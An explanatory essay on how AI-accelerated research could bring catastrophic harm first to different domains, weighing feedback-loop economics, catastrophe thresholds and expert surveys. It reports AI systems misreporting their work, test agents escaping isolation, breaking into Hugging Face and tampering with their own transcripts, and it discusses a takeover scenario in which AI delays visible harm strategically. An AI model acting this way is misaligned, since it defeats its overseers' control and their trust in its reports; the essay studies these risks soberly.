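# Which Domains Could First Suffer Catastrophic Harm from AI-Accelerated Research

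## What is a research feedback loop, and what counts as catastrophic harm?

A research feedback loop is a cycle in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which then help more with the next round. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, already run such a loop. Their staff give coding, testing and other research work to their current models and use the results to build the next ones. If the loop speeds up, new capabilities will reach some technical fields before others, and will lead to harm more quickly in some fields than in others. The fields where catastrophe could come first include the AI companies' own software and datacentres, cyberattack, finance, biology, and robotics with manufacturing. Ranking them requires defining both the loop and catastrophe, because writers on the subject use both terms in more than one sense.

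### How a frontier model comes about

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models existing at a given time. Work on one starts when a researcher guesses that some change to the training method, the data or the model's design will give a better model for the same money. Engineers code the change, test it in small experiments on models far cheaper than the final one, and compare the results. The successful ideas go into a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's internal numbers over a vast quantity of text, code and practice problems. A run can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by 22 researchers from universities, policy institutes and AI companies. The company has to divide its computing power between experiments, training runs and running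 finished models, including those it uses for research.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group. It divides AI research into two main jobs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which projects get computing power. Research engineers write the code, monitor experiments for crashes, fix bugs and assemble datasets.

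AI was first used for the engineers' half of the work. One company employee at the workshop said he used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. Models also grade other models' outputs on a massive scale, which helps engineers filter training data. By September 2026, Chan and colleagues wrote that some staff at leading companies delegate all their coding to AI, and that the best systems complete research tasks that take human experts hours to days.

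The scientists' half is harder to judge. AI systems sometimes predict better than experts which research ideas will work, and one automated pipeline produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. But systems of the same generation sometimes disobey instructions and misreport their own work, and GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark for proposing experiments or setting a research direction when they wrote, so outsiders may learn late of progress in these skills.

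### One turn of the loop

Suppose a company uses its current model to look for ways to train models with less computing power. After ten weeks, the model finds a change to the training recipe that gives the same quality for 10 per cent less computing power. The company keeps its machines and schedule unchanged, so its next model is as good as one trained with about 11 per cent more computing power under the old recipe. Staff then assign the new model the same search. It makes fewer mistakes in its test code, picks more promising experiments, and finds another 10 per cent saving in nine weeks.

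The improvement was in what *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. Small savings compound, and the paper reports that algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, by a factor of 700.

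Will the third search take eight weeks or eleven? The newer model is a better searcher, but the easy savings have gone. Cunningham and colleagues weigh these effects with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input changes by 1 per cent. Let *a* be the elasticity of new efficiency gains to the efficiency already reached, with the ability of the models held constant; a low *a* means that ideas are getting harder to find. Let *b* be the elasticity of model capability to efficiency, and *c* the elasticity of new gains to model capability. The savings then come faster and faster when

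*a* + *b* × *c* > 1.

The threshold is one because progress is proportional. A recipe that is already ten times as efficient needs ten times the absolute gain to improve by the same percentage. With made-up values of 0.3, 0.5 and 1, the sum is 0.8, and each 10 per cent saving takes longer than the last. If *c* is 2 instead, the sum is 1.3 and the time between savings shrinks.

The test works only if staff and machines stay constant. If the company had doubled its chips between the two searches, we could learn little about the loop from a nine-week result.

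The loop in this example involves only software. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* treats the software loop as one of several, since other parts of AI development can also feed back on themselves. The software loop matters most in the near term because a company can use a better model almost immediately, whereas producing better chips takes years of manufacturing and construction.

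### From assistance to an intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, first argued in 1965 that such a loop could run away. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that outdid people at every intellectual activity would also outdo them at designing machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) spells out the repetition that Good left implicit, in which the first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on.

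"Unquestionably" is too strong. Between a model that helps with research and an explosion lie several stages, and none of them implies the next.

AI *assists* research when it does some of the tasks and people do the rest, and *automates* research when it can do the whole process. A company could stay at the first stage for a long time. If AI does 80 per cent of the work instantly, the remaining 20 per cent still takes as long as before, so the whole process is only five times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and some participants at the workshop of Toner and colleagues expected it to hold research back. Others expected people to keep finding new kinds of contribution that AI could not yet make. Cunningham and colleagues add that companies may go on employing people even after AI could replace them at equal cost, because of regulation or because companies are slow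 to change.

Full automation does not guarantee *self-sustaining acceleration*, which is AI progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as staff or computing power. A laboratory with no human researchers can still run into diminishing returns, which Good's argument does not account for. In fields from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. If a fully automated laboratory's sum of elasticities stayed below one, its growth rate would fall.

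Nor does self-sustaining acceleration have to be dramatic. If progress sped up by 3 per cent a year with no extra inputs, it would meet the definition, and few people would notice. It can also stop, since the elasticities may drop when data, computing power or human judgement runs short. An *intelligence explosion*, as Chan and colleagues use the term, is the far more extreme case in which years of AI progress fit into months or less. (Cunningham and colleagues reserve the phrase for a stricter mathematical case, in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time.)

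The stages need not occur in order either. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one frontier developer's present computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. The companies now employ thousands. A one-off jump of that size might deliver several years of progress in a few months and then fade, which would be an explosion in their sense but not a lasting acceleration. A catastrophe does not require the later stages, because AI that only assists research could still produce a dangerous capability before anyone has prepared for it.

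### Where the loop runs and where harm lands

The feedback loop runs inside AI companies, in their code, datacentres and test environments, but the harm may occur elsewhere, such as in a hospital network, a biological laboratory or a stock market. Researchers disagree about how readily capabilities would transfer from AI research to other fields. Some at the workshop thought it self-evident that AI good enough to do AI research would be good at most things. Others expected a lag, because many fields require either data that AI companies don't have or slow trial and error that more thinking can't replace. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow capabilities, meaning skill at tasks useful for improving AI, from broad capabilities, meaning skill across the wider range of real-world tasks. Narrow capabilities could improve rapidly with little change in broad ones.

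Hospitals, laboratories and markets differ in their distance from the AI research loop. Finding a flaw in a hospital's software takes much the same skill as finding a bug in training code. In a laboratory, cells take days to grow, however clever the experimenter is. A trading program can place orders instantly, but its makers cannot fully test in advance how other traders will react. For AI companies' own systems, the distance is zero because the harm would occur where the loop runs.

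Harm can come from deliberate misuse, in which a person directs an AI system to do damage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes misuse from system failure, noting that a misused system may work exactly as its makers intended. For example, someone might use a model to write malicious software for an attack on a power company.

In other cases the AI system acts outside its instructions, which has already happened on a small scale. In July 2026 OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on roughly 1,200 agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions with tools, such as running code or using websites, to complete a task. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. Chan and colleagues report that the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation, broke into Hugging Face, a separate company that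 hosts AI models and datasets, to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own activity.

The remaining route is accident, in which nobody means harm and the AI system follows its instructions, but the instructions or the surroundings are wrong. For example, fifty investment funds could use trading agents that all rely on the same model. If each agent follows a sensible rule to sell when prices fall, their combined selling could turn a morning of falling prices into a crash.

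Sienicki and Sienicki would add organisational failure and competitive deployment to such a list, but these seem better understood as reasons the other routes to harm remain. A company that cuts testing short to beat a rival makes its model easier to misuse and more likely to act against its developers' intentions or cause an accident. Misuse requires someone with a motive, while an accident requires only wide deployment, so a field that few people want to attack can still be harmed early.

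### How much harm is a catastrophe?

Catastrophic harm is damage to people or systems above a stated threshold, and serious harm is real damage below it. Published thresholds differ greatly.

SB 53, the law on frontier AI developers that California enacted in September 2025, sets a low threshold. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;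 or evading the control of its developer or user. The number of people was a matter of choice, and an earlier draft set it at more than 100, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, use a much higher threshold. Their team at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over several anonymous rounds, in which the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their ratings. Catastrophic harm on their scale means, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democratic norms. The "severe" level covers up to 1 million deaths or losses of $100 million to $10 billion, and "substantial" covers 1 to 99 casualties or $1 million to $100 million. The panel gave most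 of the risks at least a one-in-ten chance of reaching the catastrophic level by 2030. Other writers use higher thresholds still. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting work that set the threshold at 800 million deaths, and Sienicki and Sienicki focus on extinction, irreversible collapse and the permanent loss of human influence over the future.

The choice of threshold can change which domain suffers catastrophic harm first. Suppose that in 2027 an AI agent gets loose in a hospital group's network with nobody directing it, and 60 patients die. In 2028, trading agents set off a crash that costs $150 billion, without breaking any law or instruction. In 2030, someone uses AI to help build a virus that kills 2 million people. The 2027 cyber incident is the first catastrophe under California's definition, and the crash fits none of the kinds of harm that definition lists. The hospital deaths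 are only "substantial" on the scale of Saeri and colleagues, so finance comes first, in 2028. If only deaths count and the threshold is a million, biology comes first, in 2030.

The two scales also equate casualties with money at very different rates. SB 53 equates 50 people killed or seriously injured with $1 billion in damage, or $20 million a person. Saeri and colleagues equate 1 million deaths with $100 billion, or $100,000 a death. Their casualty threshold is 20,000 times higher than SB 53's, but their financial threshold is only 100 times higher. Using their scale instead of SB 53's therefore moves domains where the damage is mostly financial up the order relative to those where it is mostly lethal. Saeri and colleagues warn that the levels may not be equivalent across types of harm.

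Whether a harm counts as catastrophic also depends on how it happens. If a criminal had steered the AI system through every step of the hospital attack, the deaths would appear to fall outside California's definition, because its cyberattack clause covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight. SB 53 also counts single incidents, whereas the expert panel judged harms over five years, including diffuse ones such as rising inequality. Four hundred ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, could cost $300 million each, or $120 billion in total, without any one of them reaching California's $1 billion threshold.

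## What decides which domain would produce harm first?

Whichever threshold we choose, five factors account for most of the difference in how soon each domain could reach it: how easily a computer can check results, how long a project's physical steps take, who has access to the means of doing harm, how long defenders take to respond, and how large the damage could plausibly be.

### The five factors

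AI systems improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check their attempts. A program passes or fails its tests, and proof-checking software can accept or reject a mathematical argument in seconds, so a system can make thousands of attempts overnight and learn from each one. There is no comparable automatic check for a new vaccine. Even within AI research, some work is easier to check than other work. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with making finished models cheaper to run, which is easy to verify, than with designing new model architectures, which is harder to verify.

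Physical delay is the time a project needs for experiments, construction or shipping, which faster thinking does not shorten. It overlaps with the difficulty of checking, since a slow experiment is often the only way to find out whether an idea works, but a project can have one without the other. For example, a robot arm takes weeks to build and ship even when engineers have already settled the design in simulation.

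Access covers both the AI model and everything else an attack requires. Someone attacking a hospital's software needs little more than a capable model and a computer. Someone making a biological weapon also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. The Oxford philosopher Bales (2025) worries in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that language models could advise groups that otherwise couldn't make such a weapon. Access also depends on what companies release. According to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), developers voluntarily let US intelligence agencies screen frontier models before release. Such screening may keep a dangerous model from outsiders for a while, but the developer's staff already have it.

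Defence lag is the time between a new means of attack and a working, widely installed countermeasure. AI can help defenders shorten this lag as well as help attackers exploit it. Bales sets aside the possibility that AI strengthens cyber defence more than attack, because he wants to know how things could go badly, but anyone ranking the domains has to consider it.

A harm can count as catastrophic only if the largest plausible damage is great enough. Bales illustrates what cyberattacks can do with WannaCry, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, far below California's $1 billion threshold. A contagious disease could do much more damage, and an outbreak need not involve an attacker, since dangerous agents have leaked even from highly secure laboratories.

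A single one of these factors can rule a domain out, so they can't be added into a score. If a domain's worst case falls below the threshold, it will not come first, even if research is instant and defences are weak. Harm may also be decades away in a domain with an enormous worst case if nobody who wants to cause it can get the materials.

### Narrow capabilities before broad ones

Cunningham and colleagues argue that, in the near term, self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow capabilities than in broad ones. The research loop requires AI that is good at improving training methods, not at nursing, negotiating or running a chemical plant, so it could speed up while those other abilities improve slowly.

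The earlier test for acceleration, *a* + *b* × *c* > 1, still applies if "capability" in it means narrow capability. For broad capabilities to accelerate too, the sum needs another term:

*a* + *b* × *c* + *d* > 1.

Here *d* is the percentage change in the elasticity of broad capability to efficiency when efficiency rises by 1 per cent. It is negative if each further gain in efficiency adds less broad capability than the one before. With the made-up values 0.3, 0.5 and 2 for *a*, *b* and *c*, the narrow sum is 1.3, and training methods improve at a rising rate. If *d* is −0.5, the broad sum is 0.8, so broad capability keeps growing, but at a falling percentage rate.

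*d* might be negative because, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, ordinary scaling could take AI past humans at optimising algorithms without doing the same in other practical fields, where the data to learn from may be missing. They find this plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation tasks.

A narrow acceleration would probably extend beyond AI research. Cunningham and colleagues call their two-way split a strong simplification, and think a narrow acceleration could reach whatever is easy to verify, including much of mathematics and coding generally. They imagine long-standing mathematical puzzles being solved and computational chemistry leading to new materials, while messier fields progress slowly. The chemistry example matters for the ranking because it means part of a physical science can speed up along with software.

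Cunningham and colleagues also give the main objection to their own argument, which is that narrow gains may spill over into other areas. A system optimizing only for a benchmark score might discover a learning algorithm that needs very few examples and keeps updating the model while it is in use. A model built that way might learn a messy trade from a few weeks of practice, and broad capabilities would soon catch up. The objection depends on whether a narrow system could find such an algorithm. They suspect that AI research agents may stay weak at this kind of breakthrough, even while making steady, measurable progress elsewhere.

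A narrow acceleration could also stall. If the low-level programs that run calculations on chips are 50 per cent efficient, AI can at most double their speed. Further progress then depends on parts of the work where AI may help less. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", and their rough calibration suggests that today's loop falls short of sustaining itself. A spurt might still last long enough to produce a dangerous hacking tool.

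### A worked example

The effect of physical delay is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that AI speeds up the thinking part of a project and leaves the physical part alone. Then

total time = thinking time ÷ speed-up + physical delay.

The figures in this table are invented. They describe three projects that start on the same day, each meant to develop a new way to cause harm.

| Project | Thinking (weeks) | Physical delay (weeks) | Total without speed-up | Total with tenfold speed-up |
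|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 10 | 0.1 | 10.1 | 1.1 |
| Biology | 20 | 40 | 60 | 42 |
| Robotics | 50 | 150 | 200 | 155 |

The robotics project saves the most time, 45 weeks compared with 9 for the cyber project, but it still finishes last by a wide margin. The biology project took about six times as long as the cyber project before the speed-up, and takes about 38 times as long with it. Making the thinking a hundred times faster instead of ten hardly helps the slower projects. Biology still takes 40.2 weeks and robotics 150.5, while cyber drops to 0.2.

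Harm also depends on how quickly defenders respond. Suppose the cyber project is an attack on a newly announced software flaw, and that defenders need 8 weeks to write, test and widely install a patch. Without AI, the attack is ready after 10.1 weeks, about two weeks too late to work. If AI speeds up the attackers' research tenfold and patching takes just as long as before, the attack is ready after 1.1 weeks and works for nearly seven weeks. A speed-up of about 1.3 would have the attack ready on the day the patch is in place, and any larger speed-up would give the attackers time to use it.

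Defenders can use AI too. If they spend 2 of their 8 weeks writing the patch and 6 testing and installing it, writing it ten times faster cuts the total to 6.2 weeks, which still leaves the attackers about five weeks. Installing the patch faster, or finding the flaw before anyone announces it, would help defenders most.

The formula is crude in several ways. It treats physical delay as fixed, although a better experimenter may need fewer experiments. If good choices halved the laboratory work, the biology project would take 22 weeks instead of 42, still 20 times as long as the cyber project. The example also gives every domain the same speed-up. If narrow capabilities pull ahead and biology gets only a twofold speed-up, its total is 50 weeks. The projects may also start at different times, so a group that began its laboratory work a year ago could finish before a cyber project that starts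 today.

### Rival answers

The example favours the view that harm would come first in digital systems. The best support for this view comes from Cunningham and colleagues, but they write about where progress would be fastest and do not rank harms. Faster progress in mathematics, for instance, does not directly hurt anyone. Harm also depends on the other factors, which seem to be present in software, since many people have the means to attack it and many organisations are slow to patch.

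Others would rank biology first by severity, though not by timing. Bales chose biological weapons as the one kind of weapon to discuss in detail, although he judged in early 2025 that the models available then probably did not add much to the risk. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, groups biology with chemical, radiological and nuclear threats, where a malicious person with a capable model has a direct path to mass casualties. Neither ranks the domains by date, but their premises are compatible with "digital first", since cyberattacks could be the first to cause a billion dollars in losses and a pathogen could still be the first to kill a million people.

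An AI company could also lose control of its own system. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with superintelligent AI, told TVW that building such AI with current methods would go catastrophically wrong. Scher named no domain, but a company would presumably run the system first in its own datacentres, so control would fail there before harm reached anywhere else. Cunningham and colleagues add that a sudden jump in capability leaves less time to put safeguards in place, which is another reason to expect trouble at that point.

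Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks fears of an unstoppable AI takeover are overblown. He sees centralised control of AI as the biggest danger, because AI will come between people and most of the information they receive. That harm falls outside the five domains. In an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews, reported in Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, 37.9 per cent named malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years, and 28.2 per cent named structural effects, such as concentrated power and weakened institutions. Fewer chose AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, so the poll also gives the loss-of-control view only limited support. The poll is small, and its "malicious use" category groups cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons together.

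The disagreement between those who fear misuse and those who fear loss of control depends partly on timing. A company uses its newest model for real work before anyone outside has access to it. A model that is going to act against its developers' intentions on a large scale therefore has a chance to do so before outsiders can misuse it. If it behaves well until release, outsiders with bad intentions then have a chance to use it for harm.

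### What the MIT expert study can tell us

The MIT study by Saeri and colleagues, which supplied one of the catastrophe thresholds, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate risks. They worked in universities, industry, government and civil society, and each needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantive research contributions. The team invited 826 people directly or on a colleague's nomination, and 163 of them took part. The other 109 participants volunteered or came through professional networks. The study ran in three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 people finished all three. Because experts rated only the risks they knew about, the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

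For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once on the assumption that governments and organisations carry on as they are, and once on the assumption that they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. Under business as usual, the panel's average gave 18 of the 24 risks a chance of 10 per cent or more of catastrophic harm by 2030. These five had the highest expected severity:

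| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4 |
| Competitive dynamics between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5 |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8 |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1 |

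The differences in severity are tiny and the intervals overlap, so the table's order means little. With pragmatic mitigation, the chance of catastrophe falls to 12 per cent each for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks, and to 7 per cent for competitive dynamics. The Axios report *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opens with a one-in-five chance of harm that "could kill millions", but the experts' catastrophic level also includes a $100 billion loss with no deaths.

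These figures don't directly show which risk would strike first, because the experts never ranked the risks by timing. The question in MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap* concerned how likely each level of harm was over the whole period from 2025 to 2030. A risk with a 20 per cent chance of striking in 2026 and none later would get the same score as one with a 20 per cent chance of striking in 2030 and none earlier. If each risk's chance of striking stayed constant from month to month, the risk with the highest five-year probability would also be the most likely to come first. A research feedback loop undermines that assumption because it could raise some risks steeply late in the period while barely affecting others.

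The study's categories also don't correspond neatly to domains. Malicious software and biological weapons share one category, so the study cannot separate the two domains that people most often compare. "Dangerous capabilities" overlaps with that category, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system helping to make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. Competitive dynamics, another category, could cause harm in any domain.

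In a separate set of ratings, the closest thing to a comparison of domains, the experts judged how vulnerable 14 industries were to each risk. They rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable, and agriculture and manufacturing among the less vulnerable because they use less AI. Among types of organisation, they rated developers of general-purpose AI as moderately to highly vulnerable and providers of computing infrastructure as the least vulnerable, except to some risks, including cyberattacks and security flaws in AI systems. The industry ratings fit the digital-first view fairly well, but they measure how exposed an industry is and how badly it would suffer, not how soon the harm would occur.

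The experts' probabilities may be too high. Risk specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do, and worried people may be more willing to answer such a survey. Forecasters in tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent, though with a threshold as high as 800 million deaths. We also can't combine the 18 risks into one figure, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a joint probability and think the outcomes are likely to be correlated. If the outcomes were instead independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, at least one catastrophe would be about 85 per cent likely.

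### Would a general system reach every domain at once?

One objection to ranking domains is that a sufficiently general AI system would become dangerous in all of them at once. Some participants at a workshop run by Toner and colleagues accepted the premise behind this objection, that AI good enough to do AI research would be good at most things. The spillover that Cunningham and colleagues describe would have much the same effect.

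In the timing example, all three projects get the same tenfold speed-up on the same day, but they finish after 1.1, 42 and 155 weeks. Even if thinking took no time, they would need 0.1, 40 and 150 weeks. Access and defence lag would also still differ between domains, whatever the AI system could do.

This reply is good but incomplete. A gap of about 41 weeks between cyber and biology is long enough to matter to a security team, but a government that needs two years to pass a law may as well treat the two as simultaneous. Some of the physical work may also already be done. An AI system that could hire an established laboratory, or take over robots already installed in a factory, would skip much of the delay that the example assumes.

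The reply fails altogether if an AI system plans the harm and can wait. Bales describes a takeover in which AI systems use advanced biological and autonomous weapons, which they might gain access to by hacking. Such a system would gain little from an early cyberattack that alerted everyone. It would do better to wait until its slowest preparations were complete, and the visible harms might then arrive together. Bales notes that the traditional arguments for a takeover rely on AI being both extremely eager for power and extremely capable, an assumption that is open to doubt. He argues that a takeover would require less eagerness and less capability in a society already weakened by other AI harms. Accidents and ordinary misuse don't involve this kind of strategic delay, so the staggered order should hold for them.

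### Harm from several domains together

In Bales's polycrisis model, AI causes several kinds of harm that make one another much worse and together lead to catastrophe. By catastrophe he means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, a much higher threshold than a million deaths. He claims only that the model is plausible enough to deserve study.

Harm in one domain can directly increase the risk in another. Cyberattacks, for example, could make it harder to control the knowledge needed for AI-developed weapons. More generally, harms can damage society's ability to deal with other harms. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and weaken governments. Repeated emergencies could use up money, staff and public patience. Wealthy people, insulated from the damage, might see little reason to act, and disinformation could stop everyone else from agreeing on what the problem is.

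Domains are hard to rank when harms from two of them combine. Suppose a cyberattack on hospitals would kill 300 people by itself, and an outbreak would kill 600,000 while hospitals are working normally, but the two together would kill 1.1 million. Neither event alone reaches the million-death threshold. Biology could be ranked first because the disease caused the deaths, or cyber could be because the outbreak would have stayed below the threshold without the attack.

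Even if domains interact, ranking them can still be useful if the ranking shows where harm would start. An interaction has to begin somewhere, and if the fastest domain weakens the defences of the slower ones, knowing which is fastest becomes more useful. But we can no longer assume that each domain crosses its threshold independently. How much that matters varies by domain. Chin distinguishes linear paths to harm, which run step by step from cause to consequence, from non-linear ones, in which small failures interact and feed back on one another. He classes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as linear, so timing the steps makes sense for them. A highly optimised supply chain, in which a minor disruption can cascade into collapse, may have no fixed sequence of steps to time.

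Bales's model also assumes that change stays slow enough for people to keep up with it. An intelligence explosion would break that assumption and leave some of his mechanisms little time to work. Inequality, for example, is unlikely to bring down a government in six weeks, but exhaustion works faster. Bales notes that Britain's health system had little spare capacity at the peaks of the Covid pandemic. A second emergency then would have met a much weaker response. In a fast research loop, exhaustion therefore seems the interaction most likely to change the order in which domains produce harm.

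Harm in one domain can also delay harm in another. Bales acknowledges that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation, which would reduce other dangers. A cyberattack that frightened governments might delay a biological catastrophe by years, but it could hasten one if it overwhelmed them.

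## How strong is the feedback loop in AI research now?

AI already speeds up AI research, but the feedback loop is probably not yet strong enough to keep accelerating without more staff and computing power. That judgement depends on a calculation, and one of its inputs is very uncertain. Few outsiders have been able to check the companies' figures. The most recent check, from late 2026, found faster progress than Anthropic's earlier statements implied.

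### The acceleration condition

In the earlier test for self-sustaining acceleration, *a* + *b* × *c* > 1, *c* is the elasticity of new efficiency gains to model capability, and it is very hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues split it into two steps. A better model raises research effort, their name for the combined input of human researchers, AI researchers and computing power for experiments. More research effort then produces more gains.

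If *x* is the elasticity of research effort to capability, and *p* is the elasticity of new gains to research effort, then *c* = *p* × *x*. Put that into the old test, subtract *a* from both sides and divide by 1 − *a*, and the condition becomes

*r* × *x* × *b* > 1, where *r* = *p* ÷ (1 − *a*).

The division assumes that *a* is below one, meaning that efficiency gains don't already feed on themselves fast enough without help from AI. The new term *r* is the return to research, the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 per cent, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

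During steady growth, *r* equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Training efficiency, the leading companies' staff and their computing power for experiments have all roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set *r* at 1.

To estimate *b*, the elasticity of capability to efficiency, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmark results. They assume that a more efficient training recipe improves a model as much as the equivalent increase in computing power. Comparing models' scores with the computing power used to train them gives a *b* of about 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score.

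They found almost no direct evidence for the remaining factor, *x*, so they worked out how large it would need to be. Since 1 × *x* × 6.5 exceeds 1 only when *x* is above about 0.15, each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. That increase raises efficiency by about 15 per cent, enough to gain the next point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

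It probably didn't. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside Claude Code, its coding agent. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, and one found that it slowed them down. In a survey published in April 2026, Anthropic's staff put their uplift from Claude at about fourfold. A rise from no uplift to fourfold over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point (1.09^16 ≈ 4), well short of 15 per cent.

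### How rough is the calculation?

The estimate is very rough, as Cunningham and colleagues say, and they think the fourfold figure is probably too high. It also measures how much faster people work, and people supply only part of research effort. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model. If labour has that weight in research effort, a fourfold gain in staff productivity raises the total by only about 59 per cent, or 3 per cent per point.

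But the 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the gains seem to have grown with newer models. If the first eight points brought no uplift and the last eight brought the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be 19 per cent a point, which is above the threshold. They therefore don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

A second way to estimate *x* uses company spending. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers by the value of making those AI researchers better compared with running more of them. Older studies imply that the second number is between 0.15 and 0.3, so a company would have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI to reach an *x* of 0.15. No company publishes that share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models internally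 had grown 100-fold in six months, but that share could still be small if it started from a tiny base.

Even if a company crossed the threshold, it might not stay above it. Some routines have low ceilings, such as chip programs that can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues point out that spurts could also be temporary because AI may improve one part of training and not the rest. Suppose training needs two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's use to a tenth lowers the total from 100 units to 55. Even if the process came to need no computing power, the total would fall only to 50, and the spurt would end unless AI started to help with the other process.

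### What the companies measure

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures. In September 2026 it announced that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means level AL4 on Epoch AI's automation scale, at which AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, works out what to do, tests a solution and deploys it without a person. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. More than 90 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development had reached at least AL3, and none had reached AL5.

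To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, according to Chinese technology news site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then studied how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades. A grader that overrates Claude's independence would push up the index, and outsiders can't check the records. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

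The index also doesn't measure speed. If the 26 per cent were a share of staff time, and Claude cut that time to zero while the rest of the work was unchanged, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with the AL3 work, or smaller, because supervision takes time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code.

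OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted an autonomous AI "research intern" by late 2026 and a fully automated research system by 2028, as Lermen (2026) recounts. In September 2026 the company reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take staff days, according to a summary by Chan and colleagues. Task length doesn't show how much checking the results need, or whether these tasks were the ones holding research back. Even if AI systems did the work of many excellent interns, progress might still depend on how quickly a few senior people could decide what to try next.

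Staff surveys are a more direct way to estimate speed, but their results vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of technical workers by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, in which respondents estimated their gains at 1.4 to 2 times, at most about half the Anthropic figure. Cunningham and colleagues find the size of the gains hard to interpret but the upward trend clear. Counts of lines of code can also mislead. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the number of useful ideas may not have grown as much.

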